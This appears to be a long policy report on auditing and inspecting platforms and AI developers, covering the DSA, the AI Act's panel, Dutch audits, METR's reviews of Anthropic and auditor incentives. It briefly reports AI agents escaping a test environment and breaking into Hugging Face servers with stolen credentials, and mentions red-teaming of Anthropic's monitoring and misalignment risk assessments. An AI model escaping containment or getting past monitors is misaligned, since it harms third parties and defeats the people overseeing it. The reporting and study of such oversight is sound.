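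### The AI Act's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act gives independent experts a way to start an investigation. Under the Act, the Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 people for their knowledge of AI, and they must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a general-purpose model, if it has grounds to suspect that the model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's systemic-risk tier.

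The second ground could let regulators consider a model's reach under a law that relies mostly on measures of computation. Suppose a developer trained a model with less than 10²⁵ operations, and 20,000 businesses in the EU built products on it. The presumption based on training compute would not apply, but the model would have twice the number of registered business users that the Act treats as a sign of high impact. The panel could point this out to the Commission, which could then designate the model.

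The Commission decides whether to act on an alert. If it acts, it can demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model through an API or with access to the source code. It can do the evaluation itself or appoint members of the panel to do it.

The panel's main difficulty is getting evidence before it raises an alert. It has no power to enter a developer's offices or demand files. It can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, but it must show why the information is needed. To form a first suspicion, its members will mostly have to rely on published research and black-box tests. The independence rule also limits who can join the panel, since many of the people who know the largest models best work for the companies that make them.

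### What the Commission can demand from a platform

If a platform withholds evidence from its yearly auditor, the auditor can decline to give an opinion, as KPMG did on parts of its TikTok audit. The Commission can fine the company. Under the DSA it can:

- demand information from a very large platform, and from others who are likely to have it, including the platform's auditors
- interview anyone who agrees to talk
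- enter the company's premises, copy its records and require explanations of its algorithms, data handling and business practices
- order access to databases and algorithms to monitor whether the platform is obeying the law

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that gives misleading information or refuses an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its yearly worldwide turnover, regardless of what it was trying to hide. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum is 100 million euros. The maximum for breaking the DSA's main duties is 6% of turnover.

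The Commission can also require platforms to preserve evidence. In January 2025, during an investigation of X, it requested internal documents about the recommender and recent changes to it. It also ordered X to keep documents about future changes until the end of the year, and asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs. Bekavac and Mayer could study only what X had released, and X replaced its code before they had published their audit. An order to keep documents partly solves this problem because it can cover material that X hasn't released.

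Officials who obtain ranking code need experts who can understand it. The European Commission set up the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in 2023 to provide this expertise. The centre is part of the Commission's Joint Research Centre and is based mainly in Seville. Its data scientists, AI specialists and social scientists help Commission investigators plan inspections and interpret what they find. They also analyse platforms' risk assessments and audit reports, develop tests for recommenders and study the long-term effects of algorithms on society. The centre advises the Commission's enforcement staff, who build the legal case.

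A staff of a few dozen can't follow every recommender on more than 25 designated services, especially when some platforms change their models daily. The Commission therefore has to choose which to inspect and rely on the yearly audits for the rest. Its powers, however strong, make no difference to a platform it never inspects. Publishing a plan for which services it will examine, with some drawn at random, would make the threat of inspection credible for all of them.

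### The Dutch Court of Audit

National audit offices have long checked how governments spend money, and some now check how governments use algorithms. The Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit first had to develop its own standard, which it did in 2021 in consultation with government organisations. Other Dutch auditors wanted to do similar work but lacked methods, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*.

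The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) examined algorithms in use at the time, including ones that award housing benefit, send traffic fines to the right address and help decide whether someone is medically fit to drive. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

Some of the failures concerned the algorithms' effects on people. The police had not checked for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The National Office for Identity Data could not verify for itself that its software judged passport photos correctly, which could lead to discrimination. It had outsourced the software's development and management without settling who was responsible for what.

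Six of the nine organisations also didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An auditor can find this problem without understanding machine learning, but it is serious, because nobody can vouch for a system without knowing who can change it.

Three of the nine algorithms met the court's requirements, but that share can't be used to estimate how many Dutch government algorithms are sound. The court chose the nine partly for their effect on citizens and their risk of irresponsible use, so the average may well be better. However, the court tested only basic requirements, and an algorithm could meet them all and still treat a family unfairly.

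The court also considered the effects of switching an algorithm off. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An inspector who looks only for faults could miss these effects.

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they used. They reported 433 systems, of which 167 were still experimental. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the risks against the opportunities. Only 5%, about 22 systems, were in the public register of algorithms. The court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Canada's departments have the same incentive when they score their own projects.

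At nine systems per audit, the court would need 49 audits to examine all 433. It makes recommendations to ministers and reports to parliament, but it can't order an agency to fix anything. After the 2022 audit, the state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings.

An audit office can examine a system that affects too few people to meet a reach threshold if the stakes are high, as they were with the Dutch childcare-benefits model. It doesn't depend on the agency being audited to commission the audit. It has no comparable role for private platforms.

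### Assurance levels for leading AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that private firms and non-profits audit the companies that build the most capable AI models. They don't want to rely on companies "grading their own homework", and doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and agility for the job.

Their proposal grades audits by how much confidence a reader can place in the result. The AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, run from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checking of a whole company:

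- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor has a fixed period, gets some non-public information and relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all developers of frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor examines risks across the company as well as in individual systems. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
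- **AAL-3** would let the auditor take still less for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks. It isn't feasible yet.
- **AAL-4** would be continuous and thorough enough to rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Auditors might examine the models' internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and interview staff. Very sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few of them would read it under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

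Brundage and colleagues also want each audit report to state its assumptions, and its conclusions to lapse when any of those assumptions stops being true. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas such as governance at intervals, review major changes such as a new model when they happen, and use software to monitor fast-changing parts continuously. A DSA audit, by contrast, describes conduct that may be well over a year old by the time the public reads the report.

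The proposed tiers are based on capability and risk rather than reach. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, for example if someone steals it. That model's reach would be close to zero if measured by customers. But one of their four categories of risk covers social effects such as addiction to AI, which grow with the number of users. A company with 200 million users would need scrutiny for that category even if its model were far from the frontier.

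More than 40 people wrote the proposal, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could do such audits. They know the practical obstacles better than most, but they would also gain from a larger market for their work, so some caution is reasonable. Their claim that current assessments fall short is still credible, since it applies to their own assessments.

### METR's review of Anthropic

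METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done several reviews of the risk reports published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One from October 2026 shows how much an examiner's conclusion can depend on what it has access to.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developer didn't intend, was unlikely. It reasoned that Anthropic's models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, that unnoticed severe misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave. The report rated catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use than from Anthropic's own internal use, so the number of customers would have been a poor guide to where to look for this risk.

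Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". They saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, but they couldn't search the company's records for evidence missing from the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process.

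Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The withheld examples made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

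This assurance is much narrower than "METR agrees that the risk is low" suggests. If a model is safe mostly because its capabilities are limited, the conclusion stops applying when the company trains a more capable one. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the conclusion would lapse automatically at that point.

#### More access, more redactions

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outside evaluators would instead see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

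*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"; Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

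In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had described in October. According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

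The extra access did produce a sharper finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. However, outside readers can assess the October review more easily because it includes all of METR's reasoning, while in November they had to take much more on trust. Deep access to secret material will probably always involve this trade-off, so the examiner's independence matters more as access improves.

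#### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

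METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence against the charge that it can't judge the company freely. In March 2026, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems found several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of publications. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that an earlier report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

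The objection that outside evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the biggest banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". A law giving evaluators a right of access would remedy their lack of authority without requiring the government to do the evaluations.

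### Private or public examiners

Companies, rather than taxpayers, can pay for public examiners. Very large platforms already pay a fee for their supervision under the EU's Digital Services Act. The law caps this fee, so a company with a net income of 20 billion euros would pay at most 10 million. Paying the fee doesn't let a company choose its examiner, whereas paying for an audit does.

Hiring is the bigger problem for the state. If a regulator can offer an engineer 90,000 euros a year and an AI company offers 400,000 (both figures are invented), civil-service pay scales may prevent even a well-funded regulator from matching the offer. Some engineers will accept the lower salary for a few years out of conviction or curiosity, but the regulator then keeps losing people just as they become good at the work. Non-profits have more freedom over pay. METR raised about $71 million in commitments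 in the six months to August 2026, although an organisation that depends on donations has to keep its donors' support.

Contractors can partly fill gaps in the Commission's expertise. The Commission can take outside experts and auditors along on a particular inspection while keeping its legal powers, but it would have to make sure that they don't also work for the platform.

Sharing a company's confidential material with either kind of examiner creates risks. Every copy is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A government may have better defences, but it may also want to use what it finds. A platform could reasonably fear that data collected for an inspection would end up with the police or an intelligence service, so the law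 should limit what inspectors can pass on.

Political pressure weakens public oversight. A government may go easy on a platform that employs many voters or has a powerful ally abroad, or be tempted to use its powers against one that carries its critics. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to Elon Musk hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Whatever Breton intended, an official whose staff could inspect X was reminding Musk, just before a political broadcast, of X's duty to limit the spread of harmful content. The Commission said afterwards that Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president or the other commissioners.

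The danger that governments will misuse oversight for political ends grows with the number of people an algorithm reaches. A feed that 45 million people watch is worth examining because it could influence an election, which also gives a government that wants to win a reason to interfere with it. The DSA's duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" is vague enough that an official could use it to press a platform to show less of the opposition's material without mentioning the opposition. In China, the internet regulator that receives safety assessments of companion chatbots also enforces censorship.

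Private examiners are safer in this respect because they can't order a platform to change anything. That is a good reason to let them do the routine work, but they can't replace an authority that can demand evidence a company would rather hide. The law can separate the power to inspect a feed from the power to direct it. For example, inspectors could demand a platform's ranking weights and test whether it applies the same rules to all political parties, while only a court could order the platform to change how it ranks political posts. The authority could also have to publish every request that concerns political content, after a delay if an investigation is still running. None of this would stop a minister from making an informal phone call, so researchers outside the government need to be able to run their own tests on the same feeds.

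## Keeping auditors independent and making their findings count

Auditors know that a platform that dislikes their conclusions can usually hire someone else the next year. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of 400,000 euros a year from one platform and could keep the client for nine more years. A negative opinion that drives the client away would cost the firm 3.6 million euros, while a lenient one would cost it nothing unless somebody checked the work. Even if neither side proposes anything improper, the firm can protect this income by giving its client the benefit of the doubt whenever the evidence is unclear, which happens often under duties as vague as the DSA's.

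Studies of inspectors and auditors in other industries, reviewed in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), suggest that this worry is realistic. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. Financial auditors did worse work when their clients seemed willing to buy other services from them. The evidence on making companies change auditors regularly is mixed, since a new auditor brings a fresh eye but has to learn the client's business.

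### The DSA's rules on independence

Article 37 of the DSA lets the platform choose and pay its auditor, but it limits their relationship:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row.
- Its fee can't depend on the result.
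- It must have proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics.

The platform has to cooperate, and must not hamper the audit or try to influence it unduly.

These rules prevent the crudest arrangements, such as a bonus for a clean report. They do little about the main incentive, because an auditor on a fixed fee this year may still lose next year's contract over an unfavorable result. The rule on other services covers only those related to the audit, so a firm could earn far more from advising the same platform on tax than from auditing it. No authority licenses DSA auditors or inspects their files. A platform can also change auditors without permission or a public explanation.

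There are few firms to choose from. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits, according to the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam. X's audit was one of the other two.

### How X changed its auditor

FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, was the only one in the first round to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the data-related risks separately, but never provided that assessment.

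FTI also objected that X had counted its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up added to the risk.

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the Commission was still investigating it, that the meaning of the duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For its second audit, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on any duty under investigation. The latest report therefore does not repeat FTI's criticisms, although X had not acted on them and nobody had shown that they were wrong.

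The DSA Observatory argues that X picked an auditor, BDO, that it could expect to withhold its opinions. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry body that had already advised auditors to withhold opinions in such cases. This evidence is circumstantial, since companies also change auditors over price or quality, and AliExpress changed its auditor in the same year.

Any platform can replace its auditor as X did, and that matters more than X's motive. A modest reform would require the platform to publish its reasons for the change and let the departing auditor publish a reply. The reform could also require the new auditor to report on every finding that its predecessor left open.

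### Why auditors refuse to conclude

In the first round, auditors also gave no conclusion on the systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the Commission was investigating. The European Contact Group, to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong, says auditors hold back because the Commission may have important evidence they haven't seen. For example, investigators might have internal emails in which a platform's managers discuss a risk they left out of the assessment. The DSA Observatory thinks auditors also hold back for fear of legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

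Holznagel doubts that the law permits these refusals. By December 2025 the Commission had not formally said whether they are allowed. The auditors' argument is also too broad, because an auditor can never be sure that nobody else has relevant evidence. An auditor could give an opinion on the evidence it has and warn readers that the Commission may know more.

Refusals can last for years. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, and two years later it had not decided the part about systemic risks. If auditors also wait for any appeals to end, a platform could go through five or six yearly audits without an opinion on the duties that most concern the regulator.

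Later events give both sides some support. The Commission fined AliExpress in July 2026 for failing to stop the sale of illegal products. If KPMG, the company's auditor in the first round, had given a positive opinion on its risk duties, the fine would have embarrassed KPMG. But a negative opinion would have warned the public about 20 months earlier.

Meta's case is less favourable to the auditors. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) announced that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Users in the EU had seen these advertisements billions of times. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments, and EY's first audit gave no conclusion on the relevant duties. Meta can still reply before the Commission makes a final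 decision.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to change auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

From 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. The formal safeguards were stricter than the DSA's. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. The regulator, the auditors and the plants still all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, which at most plants was less than the cost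 of measuring properly, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. The research funder 3ie gives the number that moved to a new system as 233. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** Each plant had to use an auditor drawn at random.
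2. **Central payment.** The auditor received a flat fee from a common pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. **Repeat checks.** A technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system cut the share of false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not from better auditors.

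Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audit visit. A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary, so this is a modest change for an average plant. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

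Duflo and colleagues introduced the new system as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Other evidence from the second year suggests that pay for accuracy helped. A simple calculation also suggests that the parts strengthen one another. An auditor who cares only about money, and expects a repeat check to expose any false report, will be honest if:

chance of a repeat check × loss if caught > gain from pleasing the client

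If an auditor gains 3.6 million euros from being lenient, as in the earlier example, and has a 20% chance of being checked, it would have to lose more than 18 million euros when caught to be deterred. If nobody repeats the work, no penalty is large enough. But if clients can't choose their auditors, they can't reward lenient ones with another contract, so the gain falls to almost nothing and a small penalty is enough.

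#### What carries over to algorithms

Random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy. The Commission could keep a list of qualified auditors, exclude any that sell other services to the platform, and pick one of the rest at random. Platforms already pay the Commission a supervisory fee, so it could collect the money for audits in a similar way. Each auditor could keep an assignment for three years, so that knowledge of the platform isn't all lost every year.

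Repeat checks are harder for algorithms. In Gujarat, the second team took samples from the same chimney or pipe as the first. A recommender may change several times in two weeks, so a second auditor would need the same version of the model and the same records as the first. Published commitments and complete logs would make that possible.

Pollution limits are numerical, but two honest auditors can disagree about whether a platform's terms are "plain and intelligible". Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial showed that training and peer review made their decisions more accurate and consistent. The Commission could start by repeating tests with countable results, such as the share of notices that a platform answered late. Rechecking 20% of the opinions on 25 services,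 each with about 70 duties, would mean about 350 checks a year.

The market for platform auditors is also much smaller than Gujarat's. If only four or five firms are qualified and some have conflicts of interest, a random draw may have only one or two firms to choose from. In Gujarat, the regulator often penalised plants for proven violations. More truthful audits of platforms would probably have less effect if the Commission seldom acted on them.

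### New York City's audits of hiring software

An honest auditor makes no difference if the company never commissions an audit. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. The employer must have had an independent bias audit of the tool within the past year and post a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

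The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool selects, then divides that share by the share for the most-selected group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the impact ratio for women is:

0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.70 has met its duty once it posts the figure, although it could still face a claim under discrimination law. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the tool or have helped to build or use it, but the employer or the tool's supplier can choose and pay the auditor.

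In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law.

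The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had relied mainly on complaints, and had received two in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one breach. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the right department.

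The DSA largely avoids this problem because its top tier is small and the Commission names every service in it. Anyone with the list could see that Temu and XNXX hadn't published their audits by December 2025. A law that covers thousands of employers needs a list too. New York could require every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses, including any it considers exempt, and the city could check a random sample of the exemptions.

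### Publication and its delays

Publication lets outsiders check both the platform and the auditor. Under the DSA, a platform must publish its risk assessment and audit report within three months of receiving the audit report. It can remove confidential information, but must give the authorities the full versions and explain why it removed anything.

X's first risk assessment took more than 14 months to reach the public. The Commission received it on 14 September 2023, and a journalist asked for a copy 12 days later. The Commission refused, then confirmed its refusal in June 2024. X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day the law allowed. The journalist objected that X had removed key parts.

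The journalist also complained to the EU's ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) explains that the Commission had presumed the whole document was confidential without assessing its contents. The Commission argued that releasing the document could disrupt its investigation and harm X's commercial interests, and later added that public reactions might interfere with the auditors' work.

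The ombudsman rejected this presumption because the DSA requires platforms to publish their assessments whether or not an investigation is under way. The three-month limit is only a deadline, and several platforms had published their 2025 assessments before their audits were complete. She recommended that the Commission examine the document individually and release as much as possible, including parts that X had redacted. Such recommendations aren't binding. Her office closed the case in May 2026 with a finding of maladministration.

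The Commission's concern about auditors seems weak. Public criticism could put some pressure on an auditor, but it could also point out risks that the platform left out of its assessment, in time for the auditor to examine them. It would make sense to publish the assessment as soon as the platform has removed genuine trade secrets, and the audit report later. One investigation gave X a reason to ignore its first auditor. It also gave BDO a reason to give no conclusion and the Commission a reason to keep X's first risk assessment from the public.

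### Researchers' access to data

Researchers who use Article 40 of the DSA don't depend on the platform for fees, and they choose their own questions. One of the article's two routes lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. They apply to a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request if the platform doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or confidential information.

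The second route covers data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. Researchers don't need to complete the full vetting process, and non-profit organisations can qualify.

The detailed rules for the first route took effect only on 29 October 2025, more than two years after the first platforms entered the top tier, so auditors in the second round found no vetted requests to examine. Platforms have obstructed the second route. Obstructing it was one of three breaches for which the Commission fined X in December 2025, along with a misleading blue checkmark and an inadequate archive of advertisements. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome.

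Raji and colleagues criticised the draft DSA for limiting data access to academics, who may prefer questions that interest other academics over those that matter to the people affected. The final law is somewhat broader, but a newspaper or law firm usually still can't apply. One compromise would be to let a journalist or a tenants' group propose a question and have a vetted researcher answer it, so that the journalist or group never handles the data.

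### Complaints by users

Complaints can reveal problems that neither auditors nor researchers thought to look for. Users can complain to a platform about its content decisions, take the dispute to an outside body, or complain to their national regulator about a breach of the DSA. They first have to find the right form. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (30 November 2026) reported that the Commission had accepted Meta's commitments to give EU users of Facebook and Instagram easily accessible complaint systems.

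The research that Raji and colleagues reviewed suggests that complaints are useful but biased. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes would perform at later inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets, so an authority that relied on complaints alone would neglect those neighbourhoods.

The bias in complaints is probably worse for algorithms. Platforms notify people when they delete their posts, but a job applicant ranked 400th by a program may never learn that the program exists. The two complaints New York received in two years are therefore poor evidence that the hiring tools used there were fair. Regulators could choose some of their targets based on complaints and the rest at random.

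### Fines and action plans

Audit reports can contribute to the Commission's cases, but it bases its fines on its own legal findings. Its first three fines under the DSA were:

| Date | Company | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | €120 million | Breaches of transparency duties |
| May 2026 | Temu | €200 million | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million | Failure to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products |

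Temu's fine is the most relevant to auditing because it punished a poor risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that Temu had also failed to assess properly the risks from its recommender and its influencer programme. An auditor who checked only whether Temu had written an assessment could easily have passed the company.

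Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026) described the July penalty as the largest under the DSA so far. The South China Morning Post's *EU fines AliExpress US$630 million over illegal products* (2026) reports that AliExpress has 193 million users in the EU, so the fine came to less than 3 euros per user.

Even a large fine may not deter a company if it comes late. Suppose a marketplace saves 100 million euros a year by doing too few checks on its sellers, and the Commission takes two and a half years to fine it 200 million. The company has saved 250 million by then, so it is still 50 million ahead. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught, it expects to be 150 million ahead. A faster decision would do as much to deter the company as a bigger fine.

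A company also has to change its conduct after a fine. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had approved X's plan for complying with the rules. X is still challenging its fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the attempt to overturn it.

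Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reported on 26 October that Temu had promised stronger action. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu will examine whether its recommender helps to spread illegal goods and use "reliable metrics" to test whether its safeguards work. It has four months to produce an interim assessment. An auditor might have recommended the same steps, but Temu could have refused if it gave reasons. If a company ignores a Commission decision, the DSA allows further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company that turns over 10 billion euros a year, that is nearly 1.4 million euros a day.

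A better assessment doesn't by itself remove illegal goods. In November the European Commission set out a further case, over Temu's measures to reduce the risk, in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

The Commission's investigation of Grok, the AI chatbot on X, will be a harder test. Users had asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images spread on X. She argues that the DSA's rules on systemic risk should have helped prevent this, and asks what they can achieve against more contested harms if they fail in such a clear case.

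The DSA requires a platform to assess risks before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. In the first round, auditors of at least three services recommended clearer policies on when to do such an assessment, but didn't say whether any particular feature should have had one. An auditor who identified features that should have been assessed could force a platform to look for problems like Grok's before users found them.

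### When employees talk to outside evaluators

Auditors and evaluators often learn most from a company's own staff, who know which questions to ask. In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI showed how risky it can be for employees to talk to them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

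OpenAI said, without giving details, that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its short-term interests. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage other staff from speaking openly.

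The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Talking to METR could have been part of Korbak's job, and he could still have shared something he shouldn't have. OpenAI could also have enforced a genuine rule more strictly against people whose views it disliked. Either way, other employees may become more cautious, because if they can't tell why their colleagues lost their jobs, the safest course is to tell outside evaluators as little as possible.

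A written agreement between the company and the evaluator could reduce this uncertainty. It could list the material that staff can't share, such as customer data and model weights, and protect staff who share anything else in good faith. Before a company dismissed someone over contact with an evaluator, an independent person could review what the employee had disclosed. Staff also need a way to reach an authority without going through their employer. Since 2024, the Commission has run an anonymous reporting channel for people with inside knowledge of very large platforms.

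### An oversight board for auditors

Raji and colleagues propose several changes to the system around auditors. Their main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and can discipline the firms that audit public companies. The US Congress created the board in 2002 after the energy company Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned consulting fees from the company.

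| Proposal | Failure it would address |
|---|---|
| An audit oversight board that sets rules, monitors auditors and disciplines them | Lenient work that nobody checks, and refusals to conclude without a good reason |
| A regulator or accrediting body that chooses auditors, or a central fund that pays them | A client's power to replace a strict auditor |
| Training, common standards and certification | Auditors who lack the skills, or who judge the same conduct differently |
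| A national system for reporting incidents | Harms that no auditor was looking for |
| A public register of audit results | Reports that companies delay, edit or keep secret |

Before X changed auditors, an oversight board could have told every firm whether to give an opinion during an investigation. X would then have gained nothing by choosing BDO for its policy on that point. A board could also inspect the auditors' files. The DSA Observatory notes that the British audit regulator fined BDO 6.5 million pounds over faked audit evidence, in a case unrelated to X. No comparable body examines the evidence behind a DSA audit.

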